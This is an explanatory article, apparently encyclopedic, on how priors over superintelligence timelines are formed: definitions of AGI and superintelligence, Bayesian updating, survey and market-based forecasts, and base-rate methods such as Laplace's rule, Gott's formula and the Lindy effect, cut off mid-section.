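# Priors over superintelligence timelines: how they are built and why they look extreme

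## What is a prior over superintelligence timelines, and what makes one look wild?

A prior over superintelligence timelines is the set of probabilities a person assigns to the dates when artificial intelligence might come to far exceed human ability, before weighing the detailed evidence. The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics. In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Researchers, philosophers and practised forecasters have all published timelines, and at the end of 2026 their central dates range from 2027 to 2050 and later.

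People who first see one of the early dates often find it wild, though they can mean quite different things by that. The date can also seem less strange, or more so, once they know which event it refers to.

### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Definitions differ in how much they require. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the most exact. It summarises one round of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Its definition requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more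 than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected this around 2050.

Cybernews used a looser definition when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026: a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The two groups differ and the poll is small, but the difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between "already here" and 2050. Some forecasters give no definition at all. The investor Nathan Benaich, for example, ends the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with just "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone could score that prediction a year later.

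Transformative AI is AI whose effects change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives as examples AI that could take over from humanity if its goals went wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it is reached. The change would disrupt any that came to fruition later.

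Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Here too, some authors set a higher bar. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay in which Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind reserves the word for systems that consistently outperform large teams of specialists on work that takes people years. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can talk sensibly about both, but once they are in the mist, none of them can say exactly when they entered the cloud.

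Forecasters who want a sharper target have broken the climb into steps. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses several:

- An Automated Coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it, is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give it up.
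- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. It stands at the threshold of superintelligence.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order under which US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition plausibly includes spam filters. This purely official usage can cause confusion, because forecasts of superintelligence don't use the word in this sense.

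The best evidence of how much the choice of milestone can move a date comes from surveys that asked the same research community two versions of what looks like one question. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, analysed answers from 1,580 of them in a round it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they did not give the same chance that every occupation would be automatable until 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers say they do not know why the gap is so large, though definitions and wording may explain some of it.

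This result is strange because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 2023 survey shows the same pattern, and the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap there at more than 69 years. Two forecasts can therefore differ by half a century without any disagreement about AI. Such a gap can also mean that respondents had no settled view.

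### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a prior should change in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds, the odds a person should hold after learning E.

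In an invented example, Anna gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that AI that dominates top experts will arrive before 2030. A research group then reports that AI development has sped up sharply. Anna judges that such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying her prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 4, or 50%. Ben reads the same report and agrees about the ratio, but he started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, so his posterior odds are 4 to 99, a little under 4%.

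Neither has made a mistake, but they are further apart in percentage points than when they began. Ben would need three independent reports of that strength to reach 39%, and a fourth to reach 72%. The choice of prior therefore matters a lot when there is little evidence, and less as evidence accumulates.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation was under two rival hypotheses. An observation that was improbable under Anna's hypothesis therefore still raises its odds against the rival if it was even less probable under the rival. The rule works for a whole timeline as well as a single yes-or-no claim, because a timeline is a set of rival hypotheses, one for each possible year, and the same multiplication updates the odds between any two of them.

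"Prior" is also a relative term. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That estimate was a posterior relative to the evidence Kokotajlo had seen by August, and it became a prior when new evidence came in that November. The priors people argue about most are based on much less evidence. They are meant to capture what a reasonable person would expect knowing only, say, how long people have been trying to build such machines.

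### One curve, several dates

A timeline is a full probability distribution over dates, and it is skewed because the event cannot happen before tomorrow but could happen arbitrarily late or never. The curve climbs to a peak fairly soon and then trails off for decades, so the usual single-number summaries give different years. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. An 80% interval runs from the year when that chance reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%.

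Ord's essay for Forethought examines a probability curve that Kokotajlo had published earlier in 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The curve gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A journalist could truthfully report either that Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 or that Kokotajlo thought arrival by 2028 unlikely.

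*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI overtakes its makers in 2027. Many readers took the title as a flat prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord observes that academics who name a year hope people will hear it as a median, but most people hear it as the date after which they can complain if the event hasn't happened.

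### Three senses of "wild"

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive may look wild because the event has no precedent in the data. Forecasters can't calculate a frequency from past arrivals, so they have to get a number some other way. This is as true of a forecast of 2090 as of a forecast of 2027.

A prior may also look wild because its date is far from what contemporaries expect, so the same forecast can look more or less extreme as opinion shifts. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's remark that even "long" timelines have become short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines typically meant ten to twenty years. Many who now defend long timelines name the same range. Someone who predicted 2040 throughout would have gone from seeming radical to seeming fairly cautious.

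A forecast may also look wild because it makes our own time exceptional in history. If superintelligence arrives within the lifetime of people now living, they, out of all generations, will be present for one of the largest changes ever. Later dates can imply this too, and the view is not confined to a fringe. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a mainstream panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to the level of agriculture, a "technology of the millennium", and 11% to the top level, that of the rise of humans. Together, these give about a one-in-three chance that the next fourteen years will be among the most important in human history.

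The phrase "out of distribution" often comes up in these discussions. It comes from machine learning, where it describes an input unlike the examples a model learned from. For example, a program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daylight photographs may do badly at night, and may still report full confidence. Applied to forecasts, the phrase covers two of the complaints, that the event lies outside the historical record people based their expectations on, and that the date lies outside the range of opinion they are used to hearing. It does not cover the complaint about an exceptional era, which concerns how the present compares with all other periods of history and would remain even if every living expert agreed on the date.

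### Forecasts at the end of 2026

On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because of new estimates of the speed of AI development inside Anthropic. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, agreed with the direction of the change but kept the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

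| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz in thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027: under 50%, "but not so far under" |
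| Ord for Forethought, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| AI researchers, December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute | AGI (90th-percentile professional) | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute | AGI (90th-percentile professional) | Median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065, if it comes before 2100 |

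Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in geopolitical forecasting. The institute's June 2026 LEAP summary includes AGI dates for them and for the experts, but not for the general public. All three groups forecast a much lower milestone, AI that completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

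The dates in the LEAP rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and moves the overall median from 2050 to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. The forecasts are also for when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives.

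The forecasts in the table differ mostly because the forecasters disagree, not because they are dating different things. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would more than meet LEAP's bar for ability. So anyone who gives such an AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 should give at least the same chance to one that meets LEAP's bar, setting aside LEAP's conditions on cost and commercial release. Accounting for the different definitions therefore widens the gap between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts.

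Some of the remaining difference is due to timing. The LEAP panel answered in April and May, and Ord's figures also predate the November report. The AI Futures Project's own dates were later then, with Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher at about 2030. It is hard to guess how panels like LEAP would answer now, though *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

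Only a minority currently expect superintelligence in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus, even among people who work on the dangers of AI, that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Mowshowitz worries that some of those people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, but thinks that giving it no meaningful chance is just as clear a mistake.

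## Why do forecasts of advanced AI strike contemporaries as extreme, and is that reaction evidence?

People who hear that superintelligence may be a few years away usually find the idea extreme before looking at any argument for it. Several habits of judgement produce that reaction, and they fail in different circumstances. The reaction is evidence against a forecast only to the extent that true forecasts provoke it less often than false ones.

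### Unfamiliar futures

People often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they already know. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes the absurdity heuristic, under which an event seems less probable the less it resembles typical events of its kind. The heuristic mostly works, as when it leads people to doubt that eggs will unscramble themselves or water will flow uphill. It also makes thinking machines seem improbable, because they are unlike the machines people know.

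Yudkowsky describes three ways that judging claims by how absurd they seem can go wrong. A helium balloon rises although nearly everything else falls, and anyone who can calculate its lift should trust the calculation over appearances. People may also dismiss abstract evidence, such as a statistical study, because the result conflicts with a rule of thumb. And the heuristic fails altogether when the look of everyday life changes over the period being forecast, which Yudkowsky thinks it does over any fifty years. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for selling shares on the promise that the human voice would cross the Atlantic "before many years", which engineers achieved in 1915.

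Yudkowsky still thinks physical law limits what can happen. As far as anyone knows, none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth broke the conservation of energy (though physicists had to start counting mass as energy, as a commenter on the essay pointed out). Superintelligence doesn't conflict with any known physical law of that sort, only with what the world has looked like so far. But nobody can calculate its date the way an engineer calculates a balloon's lift. That the heuristic fails over long periods removes a reason to dismiss an early date, but doesn't give a reason to believe it.

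### Steep curves

Many forecasts of AI extend a quantity that has been multiplying by a roughly constant factor each year, and people are bad at this kind of extrapolation. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later if nothing intervened. The series grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is around 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to give less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

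A forecaster who extends such a curve correctly and a listener who unconsciously flattens it will therefore reach very different dates from the same data. But the experiment only tested whether people could do the arithmetic of extending the curve. A real pollution index would probably hit a ceiling long before 22,000, and then the subjects' low guesses might have been the better forecast. The bias explains why people underestimate where a trend leads if it continues, but not whether it will continue.

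### What other people seem to think

Someone who distrusts their own sense of the absurd could rely on others to correct it. Scott Alexander considers this in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* and calls it a coward's way out, since it depends on other people being less lazy. Those people may also be taking their cue from everyone else.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people react to AI much as students reacted to smoke in a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. The students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. On Yudkowsky's reading, nobody wants to look panicky,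 so each person acts calm while checking on the others, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm solves the problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that no event short of AGI itself can play this role. When a program does something impressive, people can always say that the task turned out to be easier than it looked, and about chess they were largely right. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge it badly. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

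Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He took this as a sign that their long timelines came from a sense of what was respectable to say rather than from a model of progress.

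This is one anecdote, and Yudkowsky chose the historical cases knowing how they ended. Expecting an event to be far off shortly before it happens also needn't be a mistake. One commenter on the essay gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need twenty more on average.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the idea that people are stuck waiting for an alarm. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, but the people sitting with actors stayed in their seats. She thinks concern about a danger normally grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, and that social pressure slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

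Later developments fit Grace's account fairly well. No single event settled the matter, but opinion has moved so far that ten to twenty years now counts as a long timeline. However, Yudkowsky allowed that some sober people would eventually shorten their timelines, and he expected the disagreement to last until the end. The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the median LEAP expert differ by twenty-odd years, which is consistent with that expectation.

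Both accept that people's reactions depend on one another. If a hundred colleagues scoff at a forecast partly because they have heard others scoff, their reactions are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

### A rule that is nearly always right

There is still a good case for trusting the reaction. Most predictions of upheaval fail. Bold predictions also spread further than cautious ones, so the ones the public hears are not a fair sample of what informed people think. Forecasters may also have something to gain, since AI companies want investors and research groups want donors. De Forest had shares to sell, which was a good reason to discount his claim even though it turned out to be true.

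Scott Alexander argues in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* that a rule can be right almost every time and still be worth little. In one of his examples, a volcano on an island has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen appoints experts to watch for warning signs, but some of them secretly consult a rock inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". They are right in 999 years out of 1,000, and they look better than the honest observers, who sometimes raise false alarms. But the inscription never changes, so it carries no information about when the volcano will erupt.

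If few forecasts of upheaval come true, someone who dismisses the ones that sound absurd will usually be right, even if sounding absurd is only weak evidence against a forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 such forecasts come true, and that 95% of the false ones and 80% of the true ones sound absurd. About 940 false forecasts and 8 true ones then sound absurd, so someone who dismisses them all will be right about 99.2% of the time. Dismissing all 1,000 forecasts would be right 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, so by Bayes' rule, learning that a forecast sounds absurd lowers its chance of being true only from 1% to 0.84%.

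People can easily count failed predictions twice when judging a new forecast. Someone who starts at a 1% probability because most grand predictions fail has already taken those failures into account. To go down to roughly 0.1% because this forecast sounds just like the failed ones, they would need a likelihood ratio of about 10, which means believing that fewer than one in ten true forecasts of upheaval sound absurd when people first hear them.

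How often absurd-sounding claims turn out to be true must depend on what makes them sound absurd. In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a rock inscribed with a rejection of perpetual-motion machines would never be wrong, because physics rules them out. Plenty of other claims sound ridiculous but are true. Famous stories of mocked inventors don't help much with an estimate, since people remember them because the inventors were right. A fair estimate would need a list of forecasts and people's reactions to them, compiled before the outcomes were known.

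That selection problem also affects Yudkowsky's claim in the 2007 essay that people who cried "absurd" over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". Suppose one forecaster gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1% chance and another gives each a 50% chance. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the first does worse only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. That seems like a high rate, and the anecdotes can't show that so many did.

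A forecast's strangeness can support a low probability, but it is a poor reason for a negligible one. One of Alexander's characters is a futurist who supposedly beats all his rivals by always denying that anything will change. Mowshowitz objects that if anyone kept score, the first real surprise would ruin the futurist's results. This is true on the logarithmic score, because the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite. On the Brier score, which averages squared errors, a rare miss would do him little harm.

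### Changes of mind that people can foresee

Some people who find superintelligence unreal today also suspect that they will feel differently once they have used the next few generations of AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that they should then change their minds now. If a person trusts their future judgement, their present credence in a hypothesis H has to equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later:

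$$P_{\text{now}}(H)=\mathbb{E}\left[P_{\text{later}}(H)\right]$$

Suppose Clara is 90% sure that a year from now she will give a 50% chance to superintelligence by 2035. In the remaining 10% of cases, her credence could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Her credence today must therefore be between 45% (0.9 × 50%) and 55%. If she tells people it is 10%, she is contradicting herself.

It also follows that nobody should assign more than a 1 in *x* chance to their credence ever rising *x*-fold. Someone who gives superintelligence by 2035 a 1% chance should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever give it 10%, because any higher chance would by itself put their expected future credence above 1%. The same constraint applies to people who are nearly certain of an early date, so someone at 99% should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever fall to 90%.

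Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. He had published a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival when faced with machines better than humans at science and strategy. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and decided that 5% was too low.

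He thinks this happens because gut feelings respond to what is close and concrete. People know they will die, but many only take it in when a doctor shows them the scans. If even a certainty can feel unreal when it is far off, the feeling that superintelligence isn't real is weak evidence against it.

The rule does allow people to predict the direction in which their estimates will move. Carlsmith borrows Grace's example of a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passengers should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. They can't consistently expect to raise it to 50%. Similarly, a person who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless can expect to become somewhat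 more worried as it approaches.

All this assumes that the later judgement will be better. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will feel much more likely once they are on board but has no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. A sceptic who expects to get caught up in a fashionable panic could likewise keep their estimate low today, but they would need a reason to think that panic will affect their later judgement more than what they learn in the meantime. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self's judgement over his present one, because he will have seen more by then.

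### What bond prices imply

Investors are under a similar constraint, and they lose money if they ignore it. If they can foresee that a bond will lose value, they should sell it now, which will lower its price immediately. Prices should therefore already reflect any change of mind that investors can foresee. In early 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to work out what investors as a whole expected of AI.

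Their evidence is the real interest rate, the return on a loan after inflation. A standard approximation is

$$r=\rho+\sigma g$$

where *r* is the real rate, *ρ* measures how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they won't live to see it), *g* is economic growth, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save. If they expect it to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. Lenders become scarce in both cases, and the real rate should rise. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would take the real rate from 3% to 31%.

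At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues put a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into a fuller version of the model. They also assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause extinction, and growth of 30% a year if it didn't.

| Chance of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|
| None | Rate of 2.8% |
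| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | +3 points, to 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 points |

An earlier version of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. The academic version added evidence from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys in 89 countries that real interest rates rise when people expect more growth.

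Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects to the theory on the grounds that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If AI greatly improves what people can buy, a dollar will be worth more to them later than it is now, so they would save more and rates would fall. Another possibility is that only a small elite expects to get rich and everyone else goes on saving. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so the elite would have the most influence on prices.

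Investors could also be wrong. Anyone who thinks so can bet against long-term bonds, and Chow and colleagues estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake if rates should be three percentage points higher. This makes market prices better evidence than a panel's forecasts, because a panellist loses nothing by going along with the others. But the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while the winner can still enjoy the money, which wouldn't happen if AI killed everyone suddenly. Chow and colleagues answer that, for this to happen, AI would have to arrive very abruptly and investors would have to be unusually inattentive.

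More recently, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed down for at least 15 trading days, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely, or both. The extreme outcome could be either extinction or limitless wealth. Both have the same effect on bond prices, because extra money would be worthless in either case.

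The average covers only 15 events, and yields began to fall before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. It also measures changes in investors' expectations, so it is weak evidence of how much progress they expected overall. Investors who already expected rapid progress would lower their estimates after a release that was merely good. The asset manager PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* (2026) also reports that long-term yields have tended to fall around AI news, but it adds little independent support because its evidence comes from model releases too.

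The level of interest rates is hard to interpret because many other things affect it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among US Federal Reserve governors, in which Michael Barr expects AI to push rates up, while Stephen Miran has argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies are pulling them strongly down. Chow and colleagues think that growth of 30% a year would outweigh such influences. That is plausible if investors are confident that such growth is coming soon, but Chow and colleagues' model is too rough to detect a modest chance of it. Even with no AI, the model predicts a rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the actual one at the end of 2022, and a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only 1.1 points.

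## How can one assign a probability to something that has never happened?

Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so its past frequency is zero. Using that frequency as the probability would rule out superintelligence forever, just as it would have ruled out powered flight in 1902. The simplest ways to get a more sensible estimate use only the length of time people have been trying without success. They are usually applied to AGI, because AI researchers have pursued it since their field began. Superintelligence should take at least as long as AGI.

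### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success.

For AGI, let each year of research be a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing it. Before any trials, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A run of *n* failures has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes the high values of *p* less credible. Averaging over the values of *p* in this way, the chance that the next *m* trials will all fail too is

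$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

and the chance of at least one success is what remains:

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ trials})=\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After *n* trials without a success, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) offers an easy way to remember this, which is to add two imaginary trials before the real ones, one a success and one a failure. After *n* real failures, one of the *n* + 2 trials has then succeeded.

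By convention, AI research began at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without AGI, so the chance of getting it in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the same calculation with 64 years without AGI and got 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

### A random moment at the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula by a different route. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott had no reason to think his visit came at a special time, so he assumed it fell at a random point in the wall's life. That gave a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. If it fell at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the wall's life was over and the wall would stand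 for another 24 years. If it fell at the end, three quarters was over and the wall would stand for another two years and eight months. The wall came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993.

To put this generally, let *T* be the time that has already passed and *t* some period ahead. The thing will outlast *t* only if the present moment falls within the first *T*/(*T* + *t*) of its whole life. If every position is equally likely, the chance of that is also *T*/(*T* + *t*), so the chance that it ends within *t* is

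$$P(\text{end within } t)=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

For AI, the formula can be applied to the period of research without AGI. That period has lasted 70 years, so the chance that it ends in the next ten is 10/80, or 12.5%. Applied to other dates, the formula gives a 10% chance of AGI by about 2034, 50% by 2096 and 90% only by about 2656. The early part of this timeline is less odd than the late part. The chance by 2039 is about 16%, not far below the rough 20% implied by the LEAP experts' answers, although the formula uses only the age of the field and the experts know much more about AI than that.

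### The Lindy effect

A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. This is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to go on lasting. In one exact version, the median time remaining always equals the present age. A thing then has a 1/2 chance of reaching twice its age and a 1/3 chance of reaching three times its age, as in Gott's formula.

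Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that survivors don't have to grow sturdier for the effect to arise, though people often explain it that way. Suppose a physicist watches an atom of some unknown radioactive isotope. Its chance of decaying in the next minute never changes, but the physicist doesn't know what that chance is. The longer the atom survives, the less likely it is that the chance is high, and the longer the physicist should expect the atom to last. If the physicist initially considers every value from zero to some maximum equally likely, the survival curve settles into the Lindy pattern. In the same way, each year without AGI is evidence that AGI is hard to build, though the passing of time doesn't make it harder.

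If each trial lasts *d* years, Laplace's formula becomes *t*/(*T* + *t* + *d*), which approaches Gott's as *d* shrinks. After 70 years, the length of the trials hardly matters. Monthly trials give a probability of 12.5% for the next decade, yearly trials 12.3%, and ten-year trials 11.1%.

The assumption of a constant chance matters more. Many more people work on AI now than in the 1950s, with far better computers, so a year of research today is presumably more likely to succeed. Ord extends the argument to chances that rise over time. If the yearly chance has grown in proportion to the time since the start, the formula becomes

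$$P(\text{end within } t)=1-\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{2}$$

which gives 23% for the next ten years instead of 12.5%. If the chance has grown with the square of the time, the exponent is 3 and the answer is 33%. If it grows exponentially, the Lindy effect eventually disappears, and a long wait so far is no longer a reason to expect a long wait ahead. Davidson found something similar by changing what counts as a trial. Counting each researcher's year of work separately raised Laplace's figure for 2036 from 20% to 71%.

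### Testing the formula on the past

Laplace's rule, applied at the Dartmouth workshop, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, 91% within ten years and 98% within fifty. Gott's formula does even worse at the start, because when *T* is zero it makes success certain within any period, however short.

Under Laplace's rule, the probability of 70 straight failures was 1 in 71. If someone in 1956 saw a 50% chance of a wait at least that long, the failures favor their forecast over Laplace's rule by a likelihood ratio of about 35.

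Davidson argues that 70 years of failure have only partly corrected this early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and someone who starts with that knowledge will also give a lower probability today. Davidson therefore replaces the rule's 50% chance of success in the first year with a much smaller one.

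Choosing when the waiting began is harder. The table applies Gott's formula to five possible starting points.

| Start of the wait | Years waited by 2026 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 42% |
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 26 | 28% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12.5% |
| 1800, during the Industrial Revolution | 226 | 4% |
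| About 350 BC, Aristotle's logic | About 2,375 | 0.4% |

The answers differ by a factor of a hundred, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over another. Choosing between them requires a judgment about which years of failure count as evidence.

Some starting points are easier to defend than others. Epoch AI points out that an ancient start combined with a constant yearly chance would make AGI as likely in any year of antiquity as it is now, which nobody believes. Davidson therefore gives ancient years much less weight, in line with the smaller population or slower economic growth of the time. A 2012 start ignores 56 years of failure, which would be reasonable only if the earlier methods were so different that their failure is almost no evidence about today's. A 1956 start avoids both extremes, but it treats a year of work by a handful of researchers as equal to a year of work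 by a worldwide industry.

### Caves's objection to Gott

The physicist Carlton Caves accepts that half of all the things now in progress are in the first half of their lives, but he denies that this tells us how long a particular thing will last once we know its age. If you happened to meet a woman on her 50th birthday, Gott's formula would give her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

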